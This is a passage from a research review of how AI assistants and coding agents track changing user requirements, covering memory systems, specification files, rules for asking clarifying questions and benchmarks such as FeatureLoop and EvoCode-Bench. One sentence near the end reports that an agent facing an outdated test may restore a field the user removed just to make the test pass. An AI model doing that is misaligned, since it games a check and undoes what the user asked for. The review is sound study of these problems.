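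The record's accuracy had a clearer effect. In the second run, a perfect record scored 0.123 higher than StateForge (0.044 to 0.202). A poor record seems to do harm. With an untrained 2-billion-parameter model as the tracker, the score was 0.156, far below the 0.367 that Qwen3.5-122B reached with no record in the main run. A 9-billion-parameter tracker did about as well as one with 122 billion, so a competent tracker doesn't have to be very large.

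### Deciding when an entry has stopped being valid

In StateForge's tests, the user states each change. When a change is only implied, the system has to detect that an old entry no longer holds even though nobody has revoked it. Memory systems tend not to update such entries. In the STALE tests by Chao and colleagues, the LightMem system often recalled the outdated entry among its top three results when the new information arrived, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

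CUPMem, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built in response, makes the decision when new information comes in. It first looks for old entries that the information might affect, including entries about other subjects, since a broken leg can affect a commute. A language model then decides whether to keep each entry, mark it as out of date, replace it, or mark its current value as unknown. When the user later asks something, the system answers from active entries and treats outdated ones as history. Marking a value as unknown prevents the system from using the old one as a default. For the grant, "the partner does the fieldwork" would presumably become unknown in session 7, and a request for "the partner's timetable" in session 8 would prompt a correction.

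With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, CUPMem raised the overall STALE score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false premises. But on everyday requests, where the system has to apply the change without a hint, it scored 32% when the same attribute changed and 43% when the change spread from another attribute. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on the same requests without a memory system.

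TRACE, the system that Xiong and colleagues built, runs when an agent returns to a project. It compares the information the agent had when it left with what has changed since, and first removes entries that someone has explicitly replaced or revoked. A broad scan then flags events that might undermine the remaining entries, and a stricter check examines each pair of event and entry. Entries that survive must also be authorised for this agent, current, relevant to the task and traceable to a source. TRACE then selects enough of them to cover the agent's open tasks. If it can't, it blocks the return or starts the agent afresh rather than silently leaving something out.

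Xiong and colleagues compared the two on 60 episodes from STALE in which a change to one thing undermines another. The last column shows the best result from three simpler methods for each row.

| | CUPMem | TRACE | Simpler methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it decides | As information arrives | When the agent returns | |
| Overall score (%) | 80.56 | 58.89 | 33.33 |
| False premises (%) | 85.00 | 55.00 | 36.67 |
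| Everyday requests (%) | 75.00 | 60.00 | 45.00 |
| Tokens per episode | 1,994,815 | 499,659 | About 217,000 |

CUPMem was more accurate but used four times as many tokens. Its score on everyday requests is much higher here than in its own paper, perhaps because Qwen3.5-122B generated the answers, though the tasks differ too. CUPMem might compare better on token use in a long project, where many later questions can draw on the same verdicts, but the study didn't test this.

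TRACE's overall score also fell from 73.3% in the episodes with the shortest absences to 43.3% in those with the longest, while its token use roughly doubled. Deciding early also helps because the user is still there in session 7 to answer a question about the fieldwork. An assistant that waits until the start of session 8 may have to guess what the remark meant.

Neither approach is much use if it also discards valid entries, an error that STALE can't detect. Xiong and colleagues also tested TRACE on another set of tasks, in which the old information was still valid in half the cases. With Qwen3.5-122B, TRACE kept 96.0% of the valid information available and rejected 98.8% of the invalid information. They didn't run these tasks with CUPMem, so there is no evidence here of how often CUPMem discards information the user still wants.

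This machinery may be unnecessary for changes that people state openly. TRACE brought no consistent gain on tasks from the Memora benchmark, where updates are explicit. With Qwen3.5-122B, it scored 65.2%, against 72.4% for an agent that resumed with an empty memory. That agent had fewer of the facts that were still valid, but it almost never supplied an outdated one.

### Specification files for coding agents

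Programmers who work with agents can keep this kind of record in a specification file, a project document that states what the software must do. In specification-driven development, the developer and the agent agree on this file before the agent writes any code, and they update it before making later changes to the code. Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit, both from 2025, use this approach. In both, the agent drafts requirements, a design and a list of tasks, and the developer reviews them.

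Such a file survives the end of a session, and the agent can reread it after compaction. One line in it might have kept the banned word out of Leth's food-journal app. In the experiments on summaries described earlier, instructions kept in a separate list survived far more often than instructions left in the conversation. A perfect record also helped in both of StateForge's runs. But all of this evidence is indirect, because none of these studies compares a project run from a specification with the same project run from conversation alone.

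The evidence against keeping such a record is also indirect. Like any instruction file, a specification goes out of date when the developer changes something only in conversation. If a developer tells the agent in passing to store dates in the local time zone and the file still requires universal time, the agent may change the dates back in the next session. That is worse than ordinary forgetting, because the agent is following a written requirement and the developer may mistake the result for a deliberate decision. The survey by Wnuk and colleagues suggests that individual carelessness isn't the only cause, since even companies with staff for the purpose rarely had a process for removing old requirements.

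The agent could update the file itself, but a change to one requirement may affect other lines of the specification as well as the code. The agent would have to carry the change through both, and models only partly manage this kind of task in RevPropBench. If the agent edits the line about time zones but misses a later line about timestamps in reports, the specification contradicts itself. Keeping the file short lowers this risk, as does linking each requirement to the code and tests that depend on it, but somebody has to maintain those links too.

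A record can expose a misunderstanding only if the user reads the relevant line. In the tests of StateForge, CUPMem and TRACE, the record went to a model and no user saw it, so the scores don't measure this benefit. An unread record may even make matters worse. If the agent writes down a wrong guess among forty correct requirements and the developer approves them all without reading them, the guess gets the same standing as what the developer asked for. The company that Nurmuliani and colleagues studied named reviewers for every change and had someone verify the result. A person working alone with an agent has to do both jobs, and would probably find it easier to read the two or three entries that changed since the last approval than to reread the whole file.

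## When to ask or tell the user about a change

An assistant with an accurate record of requirements still has to decide when to raise a change with the user. It can do this in four ways.

| Way | Example from the grant application | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before acting | "Who will do the fieldwork now that the partner has left?" | The user has to stop and answer |
| State an assumption while acting | "I've assumed your own team will do the fieldwork." | The user may not read it |
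| Report a conflict afterwards | "The two-page version leaves out 15 of the 40 results." | The user may want the work done again |
| Summarize the active requirements periodically | "Budget up to 3,000 euros, no survey, two pages, every result." | A mistake can spread before the next summary |

### How people establish shared understanding

In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), Clark and Brennan argue that people can't work together without common ground, meaning knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and know they share. They have to keep updating it, a process called grounding. AcaWiki's summary of the chapter explains that one person presents something and the other accepts it. Acceptance can be explicit, an "uh huh", or just continued attention.

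People often settle for the weaker signals because these take less effort. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied how pairs agree on what a phrase refers to. The speaker usually offers a simple phrase, and the listener accepts it by letting the conversation move on.

An assistant that asks a question waits for explicit acceptance, while one that states an assumption treats the lack of an objection as acceptance. Relying on the lack of an objection is riskier in writing than in speech because, as Brennan notes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, it is easier to tell whether someone has attended to a remark when both people are present at the same time. If a grant writer replies "great, now the introduction", they may have accepted the assumption about the fieldwork or never seen it.

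Brennan also observes that people who write emails or letters tend to confirm understanding in larger chunks than people who talk. This supports using periodic summaries in long projects, where the user may return after several days and can check six requirements at once.

### A rule for asking

Let p be the chance that the requirement the assistant is about to rely on is out of date, L the cost of a wrong step, and c the cost of a question. The assistant should ask when

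p × L > c.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the budget limit has changed, a wrong limit would waste 300 minutes of work, and a question takes the user 2 minutes. The expected loss from not asking is 0.10 × 300 = 30 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If a wrong limit would waste only 10 minutes, the expected loss is 0.10 × 10 = 1 minute, and the assistant should carry on. A question is worth asking when the chance of a change is above 0.7% if 300 minutes are at stake, or above 20% if only 10 are.

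*Value of Information* (2026) gives a more general rule. For each possible question, the agent estimates how much better it would do after hearing the answer than by acting now, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive.

The general version corrects a flaw in the simple rule. If there is a 90% chance that the limit is now 3,000 euros, the assistant should use 3,000, which leaves a 10% chance of a mistake. So p should be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, which isn't always the chance that the old value is out of date. There is also no reason to ask a question if no answer would change what the assistant does.

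The rule assumes that the user's answer settles the matter. If the answer does this only half the time, the question in the first example saves an average of 15 minutes instead of 30, which still justifies asking. The rule also requires a value for p, and a model that misses an implied change will set p far too low.

Finally, the rule assumes that a wrong step incurs the full L. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) drops this assumption and compares asking first with acting and possibly being corrected afterwards. If the user would spot a mistake at once, acting first is often better. But when intent drifts silently, the user never makes that correction.

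This affects the choice between asking and stating an assumption. Suppose a guess has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the user reads the stated assumption and catches the mistake, fixing it takes 10 minutes, and if they miss it, the loss is 300 minutes. With a 90% chance that the user catches a mistake, the expected loss is

0.1 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 300) = 3.9 minutes.

Asking the 2-minute question loses less time on average unless the user catches about 97% of mistakes. If a missed mistake wastes only 30 minutes, the expected loss from stating the assumption falls to 1.2 minutes, and stating it is better as long as the user catches more than half of mistakes. Stating assumptions therefore suits choices that are easy to notice and quick to fix, such as the order of two paragraphs, better than a budget limit that shapes the whole plan.

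### Why small questions add up

Suppose an assistant asks 30 questions over a project, each to avoid a 10% chance of losing 25 minutes. Each question takes 2 minutes and saves 2.5 on average, so it passes the test. Together, the questions take 60 minutes and save 75. But if the user needs one more minute after each question to get back to what they were doing, the questions take 90 minutes, which is more than they save.

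That extra minute is realistic. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that people need time to recover from badly timed interruptions and that the timing affects how well they do their task. Users may also start answering carelessly after many questions. One summary covering all 30 points might take ten minutes to read, but it can't help with a decision the assistant has to make before the summary is due.

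The problem grows when one person oversees several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents waiting for answers from the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

In their mathematical model, notifying the person, getting an answer and waiting all have separate costs. An agent can also look for the answer in existing records. If r is the chance that the records contain it and α is the chance that one search finds it when it's there, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

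rα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − r + r(1 − α)ᵏ).

With r and α both at 50%, the first search has a 25% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 10%. So an assistant that hasn't found out who is doing the fieldwork after one or two searches should probably stop looking and ask the user.

Wang and colleagues prove that no policy is optimal if it considers each agent's situation separately, because one agent's question delays another's. They also show that an agent with other work to do can do better by asking earlier, since the person can answer while the agent keeps working. For example, the assistant could ask about the fieldwork and write the introduction in the meantime. Their policy estimates how much pairs of tasks delay each other, and in 864 simulated cases its average loss was 18 to 31% lower than that of three common rules. But they assume that every answer is correct and that the agents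 have the relevant probabilities, which real assistants usually lack.

### Drift-Bench++

In Drift-Bench++ (September 2026), the benchmark by Zhang, Chao and colleagues, users have limited patience. The agent shops in a simulated online store or handles requests for a retailer or an airline. Each task starts with a flawed request. In one, the user wants black, wide-leg, regular-fit jeans with tummy control in size 3X-Large for under $20, and 14 possible purchases meet those requirements. But the user asks for options that fit their budget without mentioning the $20 limit, so 25 purchases match the request as stated. Other requests contain a wrong fact, a false assumption or an ambiguous phrase.

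The user can then change what they want without saying so. The shopper might also want faux fur, stop caring about the size, prefer grey to black, or switch to another pair of jeans. Each opportunity for a scheduled change comes when the user's patience falls to a set level, and the change happens 60% of the time. A question on a related topic can also trigger a change early, but this uses up one of the existing opportunities, so asking more questions doesn't raise the maximum number of changes.

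A typical user starts with 10 units of patience. Each question takes away 2 units and each rejected proposal takes away 4, while using tools takes none. The agent can therefore ask five questions, or make two failed proposals and ask one question, before it has to give a final answer.

The table shows average scores out of 100 for agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, first when the user's wishes stay fixed and then when they can change.

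| Agent | Shopping | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 61.6 → 52.5 | 73.4 → 49.9 | 56.9 → 46.6 |
| Asks when unsure | 62.5 → 54.8 | 86.9 → 67.6 | 62.5 → 55.3 |
| Self-Evolving Playbook | 62.7 → 58.0 | 86.4 → 71.4 | 63.1 → 59.5 |

The Self-Evolving Playbook keeps a record of requirements, checks each proposal against it, and notes which kinds of question helped in earlier tasks. Asking helped most in the retail tasks, where the agent changes real orders. In the shop, asking made little difference when the user's wishes stayed fixed. Belief Graph, a published method for choosing questions, scored 45.6 in the shop, lower than the agent that never asked.

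Asking helped more when a request had several flaws at once. With four flaws, the agent that never asked scored 6.8 on the airline tasks, while the one that asked when unsure scored 46.5.

Many of the retail failures were clear cases of intent drift. The agent that asked when unsure gave a final answer that would have satisfied the user's previous wishes in 72% of the retail tasks it failed after a change. In the shop, the figure was 8%, so most failures there had other causes.

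Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler agent called Memory Ledger. It keeps three lists: requirements the evidence supports, requirements that are still unclear, and values that later evidence has overturned. With changes allowed, it scored 56.3 in the shop, 69.2 in retail and 57.7 for the airline, between 1.5 and 2.4 points above the agent that asked when unsure. The retail and airline scores varied by about that much between runs, so the evidence for a benefit there is weak. The agent with the ledger did ask better questions in the shop, where 46% of them concerned something it still needed to know, compared with 36% for the agent without one.

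Well-aimed questions don't guarantee a good result, though. When run on GPT-5.5 in the shop, the Self-Evolving Playbook asked better-aimed questions than the agent that asked when unsure (76% against 69%), but it found all the hidden requirements less often and scored lower.

The paper describes all these agents as performing far below an "oracle", an agent that knows exactly what the user wants, but it doesn't report a score for one. Every task has a verified solution, so a perfect agent could in principle score 100. Some of the gap below 100 must come from ordinary mistakes in shopping or applying airline policy, and without an oracle's score, the results don't show how much of the gap would remain if communication were perfect.

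### Five kinds of user

Each simulated user in the benchmark has one of five decision-making styles, which affects both how the user behaves and how they talk. The last three columns show the Self-Evolving Playbook's scores.

| User type | Patience | Refuses to answer | Chance that a related question triggers a change | Shopping | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 10 | 0% | 20% | 58.0 | 71.4 | 59.5 |
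| Dependent | 12 | 0% | 80% | 58.0 | 78.3 | 57.4 |
| Avoidant | 8 | 50% | 10% | 50.4 | 42.8 | 47.0 |
| Intuitive | 9 | 10% | 50% | 51.2 | 63.6 | 53.1 |
| Spontaneous | 7 | 5% | 60% | 49.5 | 48.6 | 51.1 |

In retail, the same agent scored 78.3 with dependent users and 42.8 with avoidant ones. This gap is larger than the one between never asking and the best method. It is unclear which trait matters most, since the types also differ in how much they volunteer, how much feedback they give after a rejection, and how many changes they can make. Zhang and colleagues chose these values to test agents under varied conditions, so the values are not estimates of how common such users are. The costs of 2 and 4 units are also design choices, not measurements of real patience.

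### Misunderstandings in a deployed product

To see whether such problems occur in practice, Zhang and colleagues analysed 16,596 sessions from ten weeks of an unnamed commercial agent platform, all with at least two messages from the user. Two language models judged whether the later messages corrected, revised or changed the original request. Among the sessions where the two judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between the request and what the user wanted. These sessions involved more tool calls and received lower quality scores, though their tasks may have been harder to begin with.

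The 23.7% includes users who changed their minds, so it isn't the agents' error rate. It also excludes silent intent drift almost by definition, because the judges relied on users' later messages, and a user who never notices an outdated budget limit sends no correction.

### How often agents ask in long workflows

*π-BENCH* (2026) tests whether agents work out wishes that users haven't stated. Its 100 tasks follow five simulated professionals, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, through 20 sessions each. Some of their unstated wishes depend on details from earlier sessions, such as a file-naming convention.

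The benchmark sorts hidden wishes into those the agent acts on unprompted, those it draws out with a specific question, and those the user supplies. "Anything else?" doesn't count as a specific question. The proactivity score is the share of wishes in the first two groups, and a separate completeness score measures whether the finished work meets a checklist.

GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity, at 67.0%, and a completeness of 65.6%. Kimi K2.5 completed nearly as much of the work (61.6%), but its proactivity was only 43.1%, so its users had to specify much more themselves. The gap between completeness and proactivity was widest in one group of legal tasks, where the models averaged 84.1% and 38.1%, respectively. They could draft the document but often didn't mention missing materials or follow-up actions.

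The nine models drew out only 8 to 12% of hidden wishes by asking specific questions. They handled 44 to 63% without asking, and users had to supply the remaining 26 to 47%. Better models differed mostly in how much they got right unprompted, rather than in how much they asked.

Neither score accounts for the user's time, so these results don't prove that the models asked too little. But when a user had to supply a quarter or more of the hidden wishes anyway, a few specific questions would probably have saved some effort. The simulated user always supplies whatever the agent misses, which helps explain why completeness stays high when proactivity is low. Real users might never have mentioned some of those wishes.

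Earlier sessions helped the agents infer what users wanted. Removing the sessions that a task depended on lowered proactivity by an average of 9.5 points and completeness by 2.5 in the three models tested. The tasks focus on unstated wishes, so they don't show how well agents notice when a remembered wish has changed.

Both benchmarks simulate their users, so they can't show how many questions real people accept or whether people read stated assumptions and summaries. Wang and colleagues cite some evidence from practice. Users of OpenAI's Codex run several agents at once and step in when one needs clarification, and Anthropic's employees have built tools to triage competing requests from their agents. Questions evidently compete for attention, but these observations don't give a designer a value for c or for the chance that a user reads a stated assumption.

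### Questions can change what people want

All of this assumes the user's intent exists before the assistant asks about it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, dispute this. They review research showing that people often form preferences while answering, and conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". For example, people judge a medical treatment more favorably when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate, although the two carry the same information. Their preferences can also differ depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

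An assistant could influence the grant writer in the same way. "Shall I cut the fieldwork, since it will be difficult without the partner?" invites a different answer from "Who will do the fieldwork now?" A summary that lists a tentative idea alongside firm requirements may also lead the user to treat the idea as settled. In Drift-Bench++, related questions can similarly change the simulated user's mind, but the researchers chose how often that happens.

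One reply is that staying silent also influences people. If the assistant quietly removes the fieldwork, the user sees a finished plan without it and may accept that plan. Kanwal and Tran argue that any system people interact with makes some choices easier than others, so designers should try to govern this influence rather than eliminate it.

Kanwal and Tran propose judging influence partly by reflective endorsement, that is, whether the person, looking back with their later preferences, would still support what happened. By this standard, a question that makes the grant writer realise the fieldwork was never necessary could be a good influence. But the later preferences may be a product of the assistant's influence. A user whom the assistant has talked into a smaller project might sincerely endorse it. They therefore add other limits, including limits on manipulation.

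A stricter standard would allow an assistant to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always meets this standard, so the standard would often recommend it. Doing nothing is little use to someone who has asked for help with an application.

Their paper is a theoretical proposal, and the experiments it draws on mostly concern medical choices, surveys and social media, so it's unclear how strongly an assistant's questions shape what people want from joint work. The risk probably varies with the requirement. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that making a choice changes people's preferences mainly when those preferences were weak or uncertain. Asking about the funder's page limit is therefore unlikely to change what the user wants, but asking whether the introduction should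 sound bolder might. For questions of taste, the assistant can reduce its influence by quoting the user's earlier words and offering to leave things as they are.

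## Changing requirements in long software projects

Once an assistant knows that a requirement has changed, it still has to update the existing work. This can be hard in software, because files, interfaces and data formats depend on early decisions. If an assistant stores each customer's address as one line of text and the user later wants to sort customers by city, the assistant has to convert the stored addresses and rewrite every part of the program that reads them.

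Software is also unusually easy to check. A programmer can write an automated test for each requirement and run all the tests after every change. If a test that used to pass now fails, the change has broken something, which is called a regression. To find the same kind of damage in a grant application, someone would have to reread the whole draft.

A failed test doesn't show whether the agent lost track of what the user wants (a tracking failure) or knew but wrote code that doesn't do it (an implementation failure). A better record of requirements should help with tracking failures but would do little for implementation failures.

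The 2025 MemoryCode study was an early test of coding across several sessions. Newer benchmarks make the agent build on its own earlier code, but the three largest described here run each project as a single conversation, so they don't test what happens when a new session starts with an empty context.

### Requirements that only accumulate

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureLoop, a set of 61 tasks in 34 existing software projects, each task with two to eight stages. In one task, a user of the drawing program Excalidraw asks for a menu that can "grow" a new shape from an existing one. The user next asks for an arrow that joins the two shapes, and then for the arrow to reroute when someone drags either shape.

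The user adds requirements but never replaces or withdraws one. A stage passes if the program meets every requirement stated so far and still does what it did before the task began.

Feng and colleagues ran 12 models on every task in three scenarios, for 2,196 runs in total. In the first, the user gives all the requirements upfront. In the second, the user gives them stage by stage. In the third, the user also reports problems, and the agent gets up to two chances per stage to fix them. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model finished in each scenario. For the third scenario, the last two columns show the average number of problem reports per task and the share of working requirements that still worked at every later check.

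| Model | Upfront | Stage by stage | With reports | Reports per task | Kept working (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0 | 68.9 | 72.1 | 2.00 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5 | 62.3 | 70.5 | 1.89 | 85.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3 | 54.1 | 70.5 | 1.87 | 94.9 |
| Hy4-Preview | 47.5 | 52.5 | 68.9 | 2.08 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7 | 57.4 | 70.5 | 1.97 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.6 | 57.4 | 70.5 | 2.07 | 98.4 |
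| GLM 5.3 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 65.6 | 2.02 | 86.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 39.3 | 47.5 | 57.4 | 2.59 | 92.0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 36.1 | 49.2 | 62.3 | 2.48 | 90.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9 | 37.7 | 63.9 | 2.82 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.1 | 49.2 | 60.7 | 2.44 | 86.8 |
| Hy3 | 21.3 | 32.8 | 36.1 | 4.03 | 81.8 |
| All models | 40.3 | 51.6 | 64.1 | 2.35 | 88.6 |

Every model did better when the requirements came in stages, whereas Laban and Hayashi found that models do worse when a request arrives in pieces. But the result doesn't show that gradual requests are easier to follow, because the staged scenario gave the agents other advantages. They got a fresh turn for each request and used an average of 12.1 million tokens per run, compared with 6.9 million when they had everything upfront. Before each new request, the evaluator also checked what already worked and asked only for what was missing.

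When a request depended on information the agent couldn't have had earlier, the agent implemented it on the first try in 717 of 927 cases (77.3%). In 76 of those 717, the program failed another requirement the user had already stated.

Feng and colleagues could recheck 642 requirements that the software had met at an earlier stage, and 73 of them (11.4%) later failed. The failure rate could be higher in a long project, since 33 of the study's 61 tasks have only two stages.

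Only 113 of 733 failed stages (15.4%) passed after one or two problem reports. This figure understates how often agents recover, because an unfixed fault also makes every later stage fail, and each of those stages can count as another failed recovery. Nine TypeScript tasks account for 354 of the failed stages but only 14 of the recoveries. On the other tasks, agents recovered from 26% of failed stages.

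### How one crash broke a whole project

One of the TypeScript tasks extends NextChat, a browser-based chat app. Grok 4.6's attempt shows how a single mistake can look like many lost requirements.

1. The agent's first version fails the tests for stage 1. It gets a problem report, fixes the code and passes.
2. In stage 2, while revising the code for the new request, the agent introduces an error: "message.content is not iterable". The program tries to loop through the content of a chat message, but the value it finds there isn't one it can loop through, so it crashes.
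3. In stages 3 to 6, the agent adds code for profiles, launching, status and themes. The crash from stage 2 is still there, so the new features are built on a program that doesn't run properly.
4. At the end, the program meets one of the six groups of requirements. The benchmark has recorded 15 regressions.

Those 15 regressions are nearly half of the 35 that Grok 4.6 caused across all 61 tasks. The agent worked on each new request as it came, and a crash like this can break features whether or not the agent remembers them. A regression is therefore weak evidence that the agent forgot a requirement, unless someone also checks what caused it.

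### Requirements that the user replaces

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes changes that FeatureLoop leaves out. Its 26 projects have 5 to 15 rounds each, with one request per round. In 110 of the 227 rounds, the user corrects or overturns an earlier request. After each round, tests check every requirement still active. When the user replaces a requirement, tests for the new behavior replace those for the old.

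One project is a tool that processes data files and records checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. In round 5, the user replaces the checksum method SHA-256 with BLAKE2b. In round 10, the user replaces the "blake2b" field with two fields, "checksum" and "algorithm". In round 15, the user asks for SHA-256 again, but only for rows in saved snapshots of the data, which had used a third method. SHA-256 is now superseded in one part of the program but required in another, so an agent that had noted "we no longer use SHA-256" would get round 15 wrong.

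A project ends the first time it fails a round by not meeting the active requirements. Each of the 13 agents gets four attempts at every project, and a round counts as passed if at least one attempt passes. The table shows the first five rounds, which every project has. The last column shows each pass rate divided by the one before it.

| Round | Passed (%) | Share of projects that passed the previous round (%) |
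|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7 | |
| 2 | 36.4 | 78 |
| 3 | 26.9 | 74 |
| 4 | 22.8 | 85 |
| 5 | 21.3 | 93 |

The agents failed more than half of the projects in round 1, before the user had changed anything, so changing requirements can't explain those failures. After that, the pass rate can only fall or stay level, because a project that has ended can't pass later rounds. Projects that reached round 4 usually passed round 5 too, though possibly only because the strongest agents and easiest projects were left.

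Weak agents mostly failed early. Among the six lowest-scoring agents, 57.4% of failed attempts ended in the first fifth of the project. Failures were spread fairly evenly for the top three agents (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6), with 14.4% ending in the first fifth and 19.1% in the last.

Shen and colleagues also tested agents on each request separately, starting from a correct solution to all the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.7% of rounds with this correct starting code, compared with a score of 54.0% when it had to build on its own work. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 78.9% and 44.0%. Shen and colleagues conclude that much of the drop in performance over a project comes from the state of the agent's own code.

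The rule that ends a project at its first failure could produce a similar drop even if earlier code did no damage. From a correct starting point, agents passed 52 to 57% of rounds 3 to 8. If an agent passed every round with probability 0.55, regardless of earlier rounds, it would get through five rounds in 0.55⁵, or about 5%, of attempts. The chance that at least one of four attempts gets that far is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, close to the actual 21.3%. This calculation ignores differences between agents and projects, so it doesn't rule out damage from earlier code, but the drop alone isn't proof of that damage.

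Shen and colleagues also report that agents could solve 57.0% of their failed rounds from a correct starting point. Their count of failed rounds seems to include rounds the agents never reached. There are 886 failures in round 1 and 2,931 in round 7, which would be impossible if they had counted only the round where each project ended.

In rounds that overturned an earlier requirement, 14.9% of the labelled failures came from code that still showed the old behavior, and 6.4% were regressions. But 72.3% were labelled "missed active requirement", which applies both when an agent forgets a requirement and when it tries to meet it and fails.

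Agents scored 50.1% on average on projects that kept their requirements in a file and about 21% on the rest. Only four projects kept such a file, so this is weak evidence that specification files help.

### New features that depend on old ones

In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) had 14 models build 32 web applications through ten requests each. After every follow-up request, another AI agent ran five tests in a browser. Three tested the new feature, one usually tested how it worked with an earlier feature, and one retested something from an earlier request. For example, when the user asks to reorder the links in an app for managing a page of links, the page preview from an earlier request has to show the new order.

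The eight models that Nukrai and colleagues compared scored lowest on combining features, with an average of 0.51, compared with 0.55 on new features and 0.58 on repeated tests of earlier features. People who rechecked a sample scored the combinations lower than the browser agent had, so the real gap may be larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the weakest of the four models whose failures the researchers studied. It often gave each page its own copy of the data, so a record added on one page never appeared on another.

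Agents lost few of the features they had built. Features that had passed a test earlier passed again 94.8% of the time. Some of the remaining 5.2% may be grading errors, since the browser agent and the human checkers gave the same verdict on only 87.7% of the sampled tests.

EvoWeb also tests tracking more directly. Early in each project, the user sets a few rules for the whole application, such as how to format certain values, and never repeats them. Later tests check whether new pages follow these rules. The comparison of test types leaves out the checks that stand in for combination tests, so it doesn't show whether agents forget such rules more often than they break features.

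The scores depend heavily on how much failure a user will accept. Fable 5, the best model, averaged 0.897 if the user continued after every failure, but only 0.208 if the user left after the first imperfect result. EvoCode-Bench's scores are based on a similarly strict assumption. Nukrai and colleagues average over all levels of tolerance, which gives Fable 5 a score of 0.694.

### Replaying recorded sessions

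In all three benchmarks, the designers chose the order of the requests. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drew its 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions between people and coding agents. More than half of the recordings came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of people's work with coding agents on real projects.

Wu and colleagues use a user simulator instead of replaying recorded sessions, because a new agent may do something the original user never responded to. The simulator is given information about what the original user wanted and when they stepped in. After each of the agent's turns, it either stays silent or sends a message, such as a new requirement or a correction. The benchmark scores the finished code and separately measures how much correction the agent needed. Stronger agents generally finished more tasks with fewer corrections.

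These tasks are probably closer to real work than a planned sequence of requests, but they make up less than 1% of the recorded sessions. Wu and colleagues excluded sessions where the person wrote most of the final change, as well as work that depended on things like live services. The correction count also doesn't show whether the agent forgot a requirement or wrote faulty code, since the user has to step in either way.

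*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 recorded sessions with five models and found that the best model depended on how users specified and developed their intents. When 16 people replayed their own sessions, 14 changed their ranking of the models. A single ranking from a benchmark with fixed requests may therefore be a poor guide for someone who works differently.

### Forgotten requirements and faulty code

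FeatureLoop gives the best evidence for separating tracking failures from faulty code, because Feng and colleagues examined all 263 failed runs in the scenario with problem reports and labelled the earliest mistake that explained each failure. In 13 runs, the agent left out something the user had asked for, and in another 13 it broke a working requirement and never restored it. These 26 runs (10%) are the most likely to be tracking failures, though faulty code may also explain some of them.

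Most of the other failures look like implementation failures. In 70 runs, the agent got the behavior or interface wrong, and in 69 it left the program unable to build or run properly. In another 57, it wrote code that the program never used where the user needed it. In one of these, a new merging routine passed the agent's own check, but the live program kept its old behavior. To the user, this looks like an old-value error, but the agent had registered the new requirement, because it had written and checked code for it.

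Agents also failed many requirements that they had little chance to forget. In 455 cases, an agent failed a requirement right after the user stated it, then received at least one problem report for that stage. Agents fixed only 91 of these failures (20%) within two tries. On one task, GPT-6 Astra confused two kinds of value and didn't correct the mistake after two reports, although eight of the other 11 models passed.

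FeatureLoop has no replaced or withdrawn requirements, so its results don't show how often agents lose track of them. EvoCode-Bench includes such requirements, and its correct starting points help show whether an agent can handle a request at all. If an agent passes from a correct starting point but fails in its own project, the cause could be a forgotten requirement or faulty code from an earlier round.

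Asking an agent that fails which requirements it thinks are active would give more direct evidence. Tack and colleagues asked a model to state the user's current intent in their maths conversations, but none of these coding benchmarks reports such a test. The software results from Tack and colleagues mostly reflected agents running out of tool calls.

An agent is more likely to fix a failure if something alerts it. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software agents often miss their own mistakes but recover because feedback from the environment catches them. A crash can provide that feedback, but a forgotten requirement usually won't produce any unless the project has a test for it.

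Coding agents don't yet reliably write tests that check whether code follows a specification. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four agents wrote such tests for 291 tasks. Their tests missed a violation in 18 to 35% of the tasks and rejected correct code in 15 to 27%.

Tests can also go out of date. If the user replaces the "blake2b" field and an old test still checks for it, that test will fail when the agent correctly leaves the field out. The agent may then restore the field to make the test pass.

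## Training models to follow the latest intent

Training could make a model better at working out which requirements still hold, rather than supporting it from outside with specifications, reminders and tests. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's output (the score is called the reward) and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

### Why ordinary training may not teach this

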